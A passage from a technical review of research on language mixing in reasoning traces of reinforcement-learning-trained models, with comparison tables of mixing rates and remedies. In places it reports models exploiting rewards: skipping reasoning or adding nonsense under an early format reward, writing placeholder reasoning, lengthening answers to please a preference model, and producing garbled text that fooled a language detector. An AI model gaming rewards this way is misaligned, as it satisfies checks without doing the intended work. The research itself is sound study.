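The format reward did rule out some other bad traces. Under early versions of the rule, the model could earn the reward while skipping its reasoning, guessing repeatedly, copying the question or adding irrelevant nonsense. Xie and colleagues revised the rule to require genuine reasoning, correctly ordered tags and an answer a program could extract. They had no rule about the language of the reasoning, and later recommended a penalty for mixing languages.

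They also considered Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that it kept writing blocks of Python code. Removing the system prompt and penalizing some formatting didn't fully stop this. Like the Chinese words, the code was a habit from earlier training that training on the puzzles didn't encourage.

### English, Chinese and Russian in Mistral's runs

Mistral's engineers saw a milder problem than the gibberish from Mistral-7B. *Magistral* (2025), a report on the company's first reasoning model, says that preliminary experiments without language constraints frequently produced outputs that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, but it gives no rate. It describes these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users.

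The foreign words probably didn't come from the problems. The engineers later translated 10% of their English problems into six other languages, including Chinese and Russian, as part of their remedy. This suggests that the original problems were mostly or entirely in English.

The rest of the remedy was a bonus of 0.1 when a language detector classified the problem, the reasoning and the answer as the same language. The engineers removed formulas and code before running the detector. They also used the system prompt to instruct the model to reason in the user's language. They report that the model then followed the user's language with minimal switching and did as well as before on reasoning tasks. The report describes these changes together, so it's hard to tell how much each one contributed.

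The finished model, Magistral Medium, started from Mistral Medium 3, which could apparently already follow instructions, so, like Logic-RL, it is better evidence about outcome-based reinforcement learning in general than about zero RL.

### Translation with Qwen, LLaMA and Tower

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to translation. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 13,130 examples of English-Chinese translation, in both directions. A translation has no single correct answer, so the reward combined a format check with automatic scores for translation quality. The models wrote their reasoning before the translation, in separate tags, and the quality scores covered only the translation.

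At the start of training, the models usually reasoned in English, the language of the prompt template. By step 1,600, near the end of a single pass through the data, they had switched to the language they were translating into. This happened even for language pairs not in the training data, and some traces were in Japanese. Feng and colleagues show examples but don't count how many traces changed language.

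These examples are closer to a complete switch of language than to language mixing, and the new language is clearly related to the task. A translator working into Japanese has to produce Japanese phrases anyway and may find it convenient to think about them in Japanese. Still, no part of the reward required the change.

Feng and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 with Meta's LLaMA-3.1 and Tower, a family of translation models. They used both base and instruction-tuned versions. LLaMA and Tower took longer to learn the required layout, and often filled the reasoning tags with minimal or templated text that contained no real reasoning. Qwen models usually wrote coherent reasoning but sometimes reverted to a single sentence.

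The comparison concerns traces that are useless to a reader because they don't explain how the model reached its translation, even though they may be in good English. It does not show which family mixed languages more.

Training on translation may have done little to encourage better reasoning. Feng and colleagues trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B with no reasoning step, and it translated about as well. On one quality measure, it scored 70.78 for Chinese to English, compared with 70.81 for the version with reasoning. If reasoning barely affects the reward, training will only weakly favour informative reasoning over a placeholder.

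### Runs that report no language mixing

Of the papers that don't mention language mixing or unreadable reasoning, *Open-Reasoner-Zero* is the most informative. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a reward that depended only on the final answer and no KL penalty. The largest model had the same base as DeepSeek's own experiment with Qwen-32B and scored slightly higher on AIME, with 48.1% against 47.0%.

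Hu and colleagues don't mention language mixing or repetition in the traces. They counted responses with phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively", and read outputs from before and after a sudden improvement around step 680, so they might have noticed severe mixing if it had occurred. They could also have seen occasional Chinese words and thought them not worth reporting, particularly as their search terms were all English.

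Hu and colleagues don't mention language mixing, though their run was long enough for it to develop if the number of responses is what matters. They emphasize that they needed only a tenth as many steps as DeepSeek, but each of their steps used 8,192 responses, compared with R1-Zero's 512. Their 32-billion-parameter model therefore produced about 9 million responses in its first 1,100 steps, more than the 5.3 million in R1-Zero's entire run.

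Hu and colleagues used both English and Chinese problems in most of their experiments. In a separate test, training on English problems alone was more stable and gave better final results. The improvement may have had nothing to do with language mixing, because the English and Chinese problems may also have differed in difficulty. Hu's group ran the test because another group had found that the Chinese problems in one dataset followed simpler patterns.

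A Tencent group also reports no language mixing. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Yuyuan Zeng, Yufei Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base for up to about 700 steps on mathematics, science and everyday requests. They describe the models' reasoning on everyday requests as coherent and meaningful.

Two of the group's choices make this weak evidence about training on final answers alone. For everyday requests, the reward came from a model trained to predict human preferences, which may have favoured orderly text. The group also evaluated the models with a repetition penalty, a sampling setting that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. That would have hidden some of the loops.

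The Tencent group found a different fault when it trained only on everyday requests. The answers grew much longer while the reasoning stayed superficial, because the preference model favoured long answers. Training on a mix of task types and penalising answers that were too long relative to their reasoning largely solved the problem.

### A trillion-parameter run

The largest of these runs is in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which applied zero RL to two of Ant Group's Ling-2.5 base models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. After a first stage that borrowed much of DeepSeek's recipe, the larger model scored 89.1% on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%.

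Tang and colleagues report that simply scaling up zero RL produced traces that people found hard to follow because they lacked logical formatting or a clear structure. The traces were also redundant. In a test on the smaller model, raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses much longer but barely increased the reward. Both faults can occur in a trace that stays in one language and never gets stuck in an endless loop.

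Part of the redundancy came from the training objective, which summed over all the tokens in a response and so gave longer correct responses more influence on the model. To shorten the traces, Tang and colleagues took the shortest correct response to each question, had the model remove redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. They then continued training with a version of the objective that gave every response equal weight.

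The trillion-parameter model reportedly began to divide its reasoning into numbered steps without being told to. A language model judged its traces on 90 AIME problems and preferred them by wide margins to those of four other recent models. These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how readable traces from zero RL are without clean-up, because the pipeline included fine-tuning on selected and shortened traces. The judge's preferences may also differ from those of human readers.

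When Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-parameter model without the KL penalty, its reward eventually crashed. They also compared GRPO with two variants that give more weight to unlikely tokens, including DAPO (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The variants learned faster but were less stable. A Chinese word in an English sentence is usually an unlikely token, so these variants could plausibly spread language mixing faster, but Tang and colleagues compared them only on reward, length and stability.

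The KL penalty doesn't seem to explain which runs had language changes. Xie and colleagues used one, and Chinese words still appeared. Feng and colleagues did not, and their models also changed language. Leaving it out was not unusual, as Hu and colleagues also trained without one, and so did *Absolute Zero* (2025), a self-play method.

### Comparing the runs

| Run | Base model | Starting point | Training length | Prompt language | Fault reported | Counted? |
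|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.1 | base | 8,192 responses per iteration | English | gibberish in mixed languages, cut-off responses | cut-off responses only |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | 8,192 responses per iteration | English | cut-off responses | yes |
| Zeng and colleagues | eight others | base | 8,192 responses per iteration | English | no language fault mentioned in the main runs | cut-off responses only |
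| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | instruction-tuned | 3,600 steps | English | Chinese words in English traces | words, but not traces |
| *Magistral*, preliminary runs | unclear | unclear | unclear | probably English | English, Chinese and Russian mixed | no |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | base | about 1,640 steps | English template, text to translate in various languages | reasoning moved to the target language | no |
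| Feng and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1 and Tower | base and instruction-tuned | unclear | English template, text to translate in various languages | placeholder reasoning, slow to learn the format | format errors only |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | base | 1,200 steps for 32B | English and Chinese | none mentioned | no |
| Yuyuan Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B and 14B | base | up to about 700 steps | English template | no language mixing mentioned | no |
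| Tang and colleagues | Ling-2.5, 104B and 1T | base | over 2,800 steps in the first stage | unclear | poor structure, redundancy | length, but not structure |

The step counts are not comparable, since a step could involve anything from a few dozen responses to more than 8,000.

The models most likely learned the foreign words in pretraining. Xie and colleagues' puzzles contained no Chinese, and Feng and colleagues' models reasoned in Japanese although their later training used only English and Chinese. This supports DeepSeek's suggestion that the base model's training text made the mixing possible, and extends it to other languages and developers.

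It's less clear why some models used their other languages and others apparently didn't. Qwen2.5 models clearly changed language in some runs, but no change was reported in others. The runs differed in their tasks, prompts and rewards, and also in how closely researchers looked at language. Zeng and colleagues may well have had Qwen traces with a few Chinese words that didn't raise the clip ratio and that nobody noticed.

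A weak base model may explain the gibberish. Mistral-7B had the lowest average accuracy of the ten models at the start, below even Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters. The best comparison is with Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained with the same easy problems, bare prompt and KL penalty. Zeng and colleagues report no gibberish in its main run, and it started with twice Mistral's average accuracy. But the two models were also pretrained on different text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a weak base model from the effect of the pretraining languages.

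Model weakness is a poor explanation for language mixing in general. R1-Zero was far stronger than any of the ten models, and the Logic-RL model used Chinese while learning to solve most of its puzzles. The coherent mixing in Mistral's preliminary runs also looks different from Mistral-7B's gibberish. Capable models can apparently use foreign words and still reason coherently, though in a failing model those words may be part of a general breakdown.

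Task difficulty is the only one of the three factors that anyone varied while keeping the base model the same. For Mistral-7B, harder problems led to longer responses and caused training to collapse. No one measured the language of those responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether harder problems also lead to language mixing.

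## How the language of traces changed as training went on

For the runs described so far, the only published measurement of language during training is Xie and colleagues' count of Chinese words, which rose. A few other experiments tracked language during training or compared models trained with and without a reward for keeping to one language.

### DeepSeek's run with and without a language reward

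Guo and colleagues trained a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for about 5,000 steps with and without the language reward used for R1, which is based on the share of words in the target language. Language consistency held steady with the reward and declined gradually without it. The decline was modest. The axis of DeepSeek's plot runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even at the lowest point roughly six in seven words were still in the target language.

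An average of 0.86 could mean that 14% of every trace was in another language, or that 14% of the traces were entirely in another language. Guo and colleagues don't say which language the model switched to or what language the questions were in. The steady curve is also weaker evidence of readability than it looks, because training rewarded the same quantity that the curve plots.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about R1-Zero, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned this model on example reasoning. The supplement is unclear about which examples, since it describes the model as using R1's cold-start data but elsewhere lists it among the models fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples prepared later. DeepSeek had removed mixed-language examples from both sets, so this model, unlike R1-Zero, had already been trained to write in one language and then did so less consistently.

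### From Ukrainian to English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports a much larger change, which it calls cross-lingual collapse. As training raises a model's accuracy, its reasoning moves from the language of the prompt to the language that dominated its pretraining text. The researchers translated the GSM8K training problems into five languages and used GRPO to train three small models on one language at a time. All three had already been trained to follow instructions, so none of these runs was zero RL.

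The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B, trained on Ukrainian problems. Between about steps 100 and 250, the share of Ukrainian words in its traces fell steeply as English replaced Ukrainian, and accuracy rose sharply. In one pair of examples, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and gets the answer wrong, then reasons in English at step 200 and gets it right.

The table gives the share of words in the prompt's language after training, on GSM8K test problems:

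| Prompt language | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 2.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.3% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 1.4% | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

Before training, every model wrote at least three-quarters of its words in the prompt's language. After training, that share was below 15% in seven of the 15 cases and above 80% in the other eight.

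OLMo, whose pretraining text was mostly English, switched in all five languages. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model also switched in the two languages tested, ending at 0.3% Chinese and 0.2% Korean, so size alone didn't prevent the switch. Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 90% in both.

The paper also concludes that GRPO pushes all models towards their dominant language, and that the drift is worst for languages with little pretraining text. The table supports this only loosely. Qwen kept reasoning in Ukrainian but not in Thai, while Llama did the opposite. Every large switch was also into English, so these runs can't distinguish drift towards the dominant pretraining language from drift towards English in particular. Distinguishing them would require a model pretrained mostly on another language.

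### Harder problems and wider sampling

A Korean experiment in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* suggests that problem difficulty can affect the language of traces, which Mistral-7B's collapse on hard problems had left unclear. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers added translated problems from Zeng and colleagues' harder collection, the Korean share at the same point was 14.5%. On MATH-500, it was 2.1%.

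The change carried over to general-knowledge questions in Korean, where the model trained on the harder mix used 23.4% Korean words, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on GSM8K alone. The extra problems also made the training set larger and more varied, so difficulty may not fully explain the change. The model switched to English rather than producing gibberish as Mistral-7B did.

Sampling settings also affected the language of the traces. The Ukrainian run used a temperature of 1 with no restriction on tokens, and ended with 0.3% Ukrainian. At a temperature of 0.8, the same model ended with 81.2%. Sampling only from the most probable tokens that together held 80% of the probability had almost the same effect. Narrower sampling probably produced fewer English attempts for training to reinforce. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's attempts at a temperature of 1, the setting at which Llama switched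 to English.

Adding Korean problems to the Ukrainian ones didn't help, but a mix of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems kept the share of Ukrainian at 79.6%. The researchers also tried three direct remedies:

- Adding half of the trace's Ukrainian word share to the reward left 81.6% of words in Ukrainian.
- A fixed bonus for traces that were at least half Ukrainian left 85.0%.
- Discarding mostly English attempts and sampling again left 88.0%.

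It's unclear whether these remedies fully preserved the model's Ukrainian, because the changes listed in two of the paper's tables imply different starting points, 82.9% and 97.9%.

### Zero RL on Chinese and German questions

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) came closest to R1-Zero's training method in *Beyond English-Centric Training*. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-3B-Base without fine-tuning it first. They trained separate models on English, Chinese and German versions of mathematics problems, and fine-tuned others on worked solutions for comparison. The table shows each model's language consistency on test questions in three languages.

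| Model | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99.4% | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuned on Chinese | 99.7% | 98.9% | 81.3% |
| Fine-tuned on German | 94.2% | 85.5% | 99.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on English | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on Chinese | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reinforcement learning on German | 99.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

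The model fine-tuned on Chinese had a consistency of 98.9% on Chinese questions, which is the fair comparison with the 0.0%. The 99.7% that Huang and colleagues cite is its score on English questions.

Reinforcement learning on English problems barely changed how the model handled Chinese and German. Training on either Chinese or German problems changed how it handled both of those languages. A developer who trained on Chinese problems and then tested only in English would have seen nothing wrong.

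Traces could contain some German even when the score was 0.0%. Huang and colleagues print one trace, for a question about a cake sale, that is in English except for the German word "Kekse" (cookies). The percentages appear to come from judging each trace as a whole, so this one would not count as German.

These results are hard to reconcile with those for the Qwen2.5-1.5B model, which kept 92.9% of its words in Chinese after training on Chinese GSM8K. The different measures can't explain the gap, since a trace with that much Chinese would normally count as Chinese. Huang and colleagues used a base model rather than an instruction-trained one, and they took problems from a second dataset as well as GSM8K. Either difference could matter. An effect from using a base model would fit Li and colleagues' finding that instruction-trained models mix languages less than base models do.

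Huang and colleagues also tried prompts that told the model which language to use. With these prompts, the Chinese-trained model reached 99.6% on Chinese questions, but the German-trained model stayed at 0.0% on German ones. When they also made language consistency half of the reward, both models scored above 98% in all three languages. They measured only finished models, so it's not known when in training the switch happened.

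### Accuracy-only runs that started from fine-tuned models

*Think Natively* includes a version of its training that rewarded only correct answers. The researchers trained DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 3,000 problems in each of Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Both models ended with a language consistency of 0.00% in all five languages, as well as in Spanish, Arabic and Vietnamese, which were not in the training problems.

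A response passes this measure only if the detector finds the prompt's language, and no other, in both the reasoning and the answer. For a Japanese prompt, a half-Japanese trace therefore scores the same as one with no Japanese. But *Think Natively* describes the accuracy-only models as most likely to answer in English, so most of the failures were probably complete switches to another language.

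Most responses failed before this training began. The original models passed 6% and 8% of the time on the five languages. The accuracy-only runs may have started somewhat higher, because one set of results for the smaller model matches those of a variant first fine-tuned on traces in the five languages. After that fine-tuning, the smaller model passed 24% of the time.

Chinese was the exception. The smaller model still passed on 55.23% of Chinese prompts after accuracy-only training, and the larger one on 85.86%.

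With a language bonus worth a ninth as much as a correct answer, the smaller model still scored zero in all five training languages. The larger one scored between 90% and 100% in four of them and zero in Korean. A language reward worked for DeepSeek, but these results show that not every such reward will.

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* reports a clearer before-and-after comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on a large set of English reasoning and a smaller set in the same five languages, then ran 600 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They measured the share of lines in the reasoning that were in the prompt's language. On one set of competition problems, that share fell from 59–97% after fine-tuning, depending on the language, to 0–3% after reinforcement learning. For the 8-billion-parameter version,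 it fell from 71–99% to 4–10%.

### A Greek run that did not switch

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, cite *Think Natively* for the finding that, in small models, an accuracy-only reward cut language consistency to zero and a language reward repaired it "at no accuracy cost". Consistency did fall to zero, although it was already low. The claim about accuracy holds only in comparison with the models before training, because the models trained with the accuracy-only reward were more accurate than those trained with the language reward.

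In their own experiment, by contrast, GRPO barely changed how often a model reasoned in Greek on Greek questions. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had always reasoned in English, to reason in the language of the question. After this, 97.98% of its traces on Greek questions were in Greek. They then applied GRPO with rewards for a correct answer, the right format and finishing within the length limit, but none for language. The share afterwards was 98.22%, compared with 98.06% for a control model trained on random rewards.

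This is a counterexample, but several features of the run may have helped keep the model reasoning in Greek. The run used only 16,000 responses and updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. It included as many English questions as Greek ones and used a sampling temperature of 0.7. The model also rarely reasoned in English after a Greek question, so training had few such traces to reinforce. Kirouane and Petrocheilos limit the result to their scale and settings.

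### Wholesale switches and mixed traces

With prompts in languages other than English, the main change in these experiments was a wholesale switch to English. But some of the averages conceal mixing. On an easier test in Korean, the accuracy-only 8-billion-parameter model in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* wrote 30.2% of its steps in Korean and got 79.9% of the answers right. If the Korean steps had all come from wholly Korean traces of typical accuracy, about 24% of responses would have been both correct and in Korean:

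$$0.302 \times 0.799 \approx 0.24$$

Only 2.0% were both correct and at least 90% Korean. Most of the Korean was therefore probably in traces that also contained English.

Milder mixing also occurred in models that kept to the prompt's language. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* includes a Korean solution with English headings such as "Initial Investment" and "Annual Revenue". A Korean reader who knows a little English could follow it easily.

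None of these experiments shows the fault DeepSeek described in R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in one response. When asked questions in English, the three models Huang and colleagues trained with plain reinforcement learning scored at least 99.7%, and the smaller accuracy-only model in *Think Natively* improved from 91.01% to 99.61%. But a language detector can easily miss a few Chinese words in an English trace, so these scores don't rule out the kind of mixing that Xie and colleagues counted.

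### Garbled traces that pass a detector

A reward based on a detector can also make the measurements misleading. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* used its own base models to retrain M-Thinker, the model from *Think Natively*, then asked the retrained model in Thai for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a terminating decimal.

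The model answered correctly, but its reasoning switched between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence, with occasional Korean words. The detector gave Thai a confidence score of more than 99.99%, but that score doesn't measure how much of the text is Thai.

The researchers attribute the garbling to a conflict between two rewards. One required the response to pass as Thai, while the other, scored by a stronger model, favoured reasoning that matched the model's own English solution. Garbled text could satisfy both. A simpler run with only the answer reward and a small detector-based bonus largely avoided the problem.

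The share of M-Thinker's responses that were both correct and in the right language fell from 38.2% to 22.9% when the proportion of steps required to be in that language rose from 80% to 95%. For the researchers' own method, which scored each line separately, it fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

### Gradual or sudden change

DeepSeek's curve declined over thousands of steps, while Llama switched from Ukrainian in about 150. Part of the difference may be that each step of the Llama run included more responses. That run used a modified version of Zeng and colleagues' settings, which had 8,192 responses per step. If it kept that number, the switch took about 1.2 million responses. DeepSeek doesn't give the number for its small-model run, but at R1-Zero's 512 per step, 1.2 million responses would take about 2,400 steps, nearly half of that run.

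The accuracy-only Qwen3 runs used at least 150,000 responses, roughly ten times as many as the Greek run. Their learning rate was also five times higher, so each batch could change the model more, and the number of responses alone doesn't fully measure the amount of training.

A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If a model starts to answer a few more questions entirely in English at each training step, the average share of target-language words falls gradually, even though each affected trace has switched completely. This could explain DeepSeek's curve, or the model could have added a few more foreign words to every trace. Telling which happened would require the traces themselves or the distribution of their word shares.

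Language drift doesn't always increase with more training steps. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on Korean GSM8K problems, 94.3% of the words in its traces were Korean after 1,000 steps and 94.0% after 2,000.

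## How often finished models mix languages

Li and colleagues sampled reasoning traces from R1-Zero and nine other models, using English and Chinese prompts, and counted those that mixed languages. Two other studies cover many more languages but do not include R1-Zero.

### Ten models on the same problems

Each model answered the MATH-500 problems in English and in Chinese. Li and colleagues translated the problems with GPT-4o and corrected the translations by hand. They used greedy decoding throughout. They asked the models without reasoning training for long worked solutions, to make the responses similar in length. A response counted as mixed if it switched between English and Chinese at least once outside its formulas.

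| Model | Training | Mixed responses, Chinese prompts | Switches per problem, Chinese prompts | Tokens in English, Chinese prompts | Mixed responses, English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | base model | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning, then preference rewards | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | not disclosed in detail | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% | 0.6% |
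| QwQ-32B | RL after fine-tuning | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | base model | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | fine-tuning, then preference rewards | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | zero RL | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RL after fine-tuning | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% | 0.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | imitation | 23.6% | 2.46 | 0.31% | 0.0% |
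| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 21.2% | 1.94 | 0.24% | 0.0% |

QwQ-32B-Preview stands out for mixing languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese prompts, with an average of 7.22 switches per problem, but in only 0.6% of its responses to English ones. The model's page on OpenRouter, a service that hosts many developers' models, includes a warning that it may switch languages unexpectedly or get stuck in circular reasoning. Li and colleagues class it as a model trained on verifiable answers, but Alibaba has not described its training in detail, so its rate is weak evidence about zero RL.

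Its successor, QwQ-32B, mixed languages in 29.2% of responses to the same Chinese prompts. Li and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have added a language constraint. According to Weights & Biases' *QwQ 32B R1 Performance with 20x less parameters*, Alibaba first fine-tuned QwQ-32B on long reasoning examples and then rewarded it for correct outcomes. DeepSeek trained R1 in a similar order.

### R1-Zero's result

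R1-Zero mixed languages in 10.9% of its responses to Chinese prompts and in none of its responses to English ones. The true rate for English prompts is probably very low on these problems, because even at a rate of 1%, a sample of 500 responses would have less than a 1% chance of containing no mixed ones. DeepSeek had warned that models might mix languages whatever the language of the question, but in this test R1-Zero did so only after Chinese questions.

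Li and colleagues report that R1-Zero mixed languages less often than R1, although DeepSeek describes mixing as a fault of R1-Zero that it tried to correct in R1. They suspect the cause is their use of greedy decoding, which leaves out the less likely switches that random sampling would sometimes produce.

The choice of measure may matter as much. R1 mixed languages in more of its responses, but R1-Zero had a larger share of English tokens after Chinese prompts (0.82% against 0.38%). R1 was more consistent when measured by the share of text in the prompt's language, which is close to what DeepSeek rewarded.

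The two models also seem to have mixed languages differently. Dividing the switches by the share of mixed responses gives about 16 switches per mixed response for R1 and about two for R1-Zero. R1 apparently scattered short English expressions through its Chinese, while R1-Zero more often switched to English and back once. A few responses entirely in English could also explain R1-Zero's larger share of English. These don't count as mixed, but four among 500 would account for nearly all of the 0.82%.

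R1-Zero could well mix languages more often on harder questions than on MATH-500, which was fairly easy for it by the end of training. The other models in these studies generally mixed languages more on harder problems.

### Comparing stages of training

Li and colleagues conclude from these counts that reinforcement learning on verifiable answers is the stage that triggers language mixing. The Qwen models fit this conclusion well. Their rate of mixing fell from 14.8% in the base model to 8.8% in the instruction-tuned model, then rose to 77.4% and 29.2% in the two reasoning models.

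R1-Zero fits this pattern poorly. It was trained with reinforcement learning and no fine-tuning, yet it mixed languages only slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 and less often than the Qwen base model. The natural comparison is with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had a mixing rate of 32.2%. But Li and colleagues discount that figure because the base model often rambled about irrelevant things and failed to stop.

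The two distilled models mixed languages in more than a fifth of their responses to Chinese prompts, although they learned by imitating examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own. Some of the mixing in R1 may therefore have come from its fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek's filter for mixed language may have let short English expressions through.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strictly controlled comparison and call their claim preliminary. The closest they came was comparing saved checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a small model made by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On English problems, the share of responses that mixed languages rose from 25.0% before this training to 65.6% at step 400 and 100% by step 1,800.

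That is a large rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which two larger distilled models never mixed languages after English prompts. The model's size may explain part of the difference. The sample may also have been small, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/64. Because this model had learned from reasoning examples before GRPO, the experiment concerns reinforcement learning after imitation, not zero RL.

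### Kinds of switch

Li and colleagues sorted the switches in QwQ-32B-Preview's output into four patterns. The most common was a short phrase in the other language, apparently chosen because it was more precise or took fewer tokens. The model also used English for technical terms, as in this sentence from a Chinese solution:

> 我记得有 polynomial long division 这种方法。
>
> "I remember there's a method called polynomial long division."

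In a third pattern, the model used stock expressions, such as writing "wait a minute" before checking a step in Chinese or putting the English heading "Final Answer" above its result. Li and colleagues think it may have picked these up from fine-tuning examples. In the fourth pattern, the model switched entirely to the other language when it got stuck on a problem, and often still didn't reach a correct solution.

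Some of these patterns trouble a reader much more than others. A solution written in Chinese except for the heading "Final Answer" counts as mixed, just like one that changes language in every other sentence. The 77.4% is therefore higher than the share of responses a Chinese reader would have trouble following, although an average of seven switches per problem means that many responses mixed languages in more than a heading.

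Switches from English to Chinese were rare but could be just as brief. In one published example, the model works through a currency puzzle in English, writes "一致的结果是" ("the consistent result is") just before the answer, and continues in English.

Lin and Jurgens describe a different pattern in traces from a wider range of languages. Models often translated parts of the question into a language with more training text, or reasoned in that language while quoting the question in its original language. A mostly English trace that quotes an Arabic question is mixed differently from a Chinese solution with a few English terms.

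### Other languages and harder questions

Wang and colleagues tested twelve models: DeepSeek-R1, its six distilled versions, QwQ-32B, three Qwen3 models and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They lacked the computing resources to test R1-Zero. One set of questions contained knights-and-knaves puzzles in six languages, with seven levels of difficulty based on the number of characters, from two to eight. The other covered 18 school, university and professional subjects in 15 languages.

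They measured mixing by the entropy of the languages across each dataset. If only two languages are involved, an entropy of 0.02 (with natural logarithms) corresponds to about 0.3% of the text being in the less common one, and 0.48 to about 18%. These are the results for four of the models on the puzzles:

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | French | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
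| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing is most common when the prompt is in neither English nor Chinese. The French and Hindi results support this in all four models, but the Arabic and Japanese results do so in only two. The low Japanese scores could also come from models switching entirely to another language instead of mixing.

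Distilled models had higher average entropy than the models DeepSeek started from. R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the largest rise, from 0.07 to 0.23. But the change varied by language, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had lower entropy than its starting model on Chinese prompts.

The models kept more closely to the prompt's language in their final answers than in their traces, so someone who reads only the answers would underestimate how much the models mix languages when they reason.

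Entropy mostly rose with difficulty. R1-Distill-Llama-70B's entropy, averaged over languages, was 0.11 on elementary mathematics questions, 0.32 on high-school questions and 0.39 on college questions. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 0.04, 0.27 and 0.35. Entropy was also higher in technical subjects than in the humanities and social sciences, although the models' accuracy did not suggest that the technical subjects were harder.

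Mathematical notation may explain some of this. Many of the "unknown" lines are mostly symbols, and if they count towards the entropy, a trace with more notation will score higher even if it has no more foreign words. The puzzles need much less notation, so the rise on them is better evidence that difficulty increases mixing. Li and colleagues, who removed formulas, also found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages slightly more often per token in longer responses. Harder problems led to longer responses.

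Another complication is that Wang and colleagues left out unfinished traces. DeepSeek-R1 finished every puzzle, but R1-Distill-Llama-70B failed to finish between 22% and 32% of the Hindi ones, depending on the level, and Qwen3-4B never finished one in Japanese. The smallest distilled model finished 91% of two-character puzzles but only 71% of eight-character ones. The analysis therefore leaves out more traces at the levels where mixing seems most common.

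Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1 sometimes wrote incoherent text when its input or its own reasoning became very long.

### When a model is told which language to use

In some studies, researchers instruct a model to reason in a particular language and measure how often it complies. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), compliance was perfect in English and generally high in other languages, but two distilled R1 models frequently switched to Chinese when told to reason in Japanese. Qwen2.5-Math-7B typically wrote a few coherent sentences in French, Afrikaans or Swahili before switching to English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study of Japanese, also reports that models revert to other languages.

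Larger models may comply more often. In *x1* (2026), the compliance rate in Swahili was 26.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 49.6% for the 14-billion one and 64.0% for the 32-billion one. These figures measure instruction following, so they can't be compared with the rates of spontaneous mixing that Li and colleagues report.

### The CORE corpus

Lin and Jurgens assembled their 7,000 traces, which they call the Code-Switched Reasoning corpus (CORE), from 15 models, 18 languages and seven datasets. They generated some of the traces and took others from existing collections. The questions range from mathematics and coding to law and moral dilemmas.

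Neither R1-Zero nor any other zero RL model is in CORE or among the models Wang and colleagues tested:

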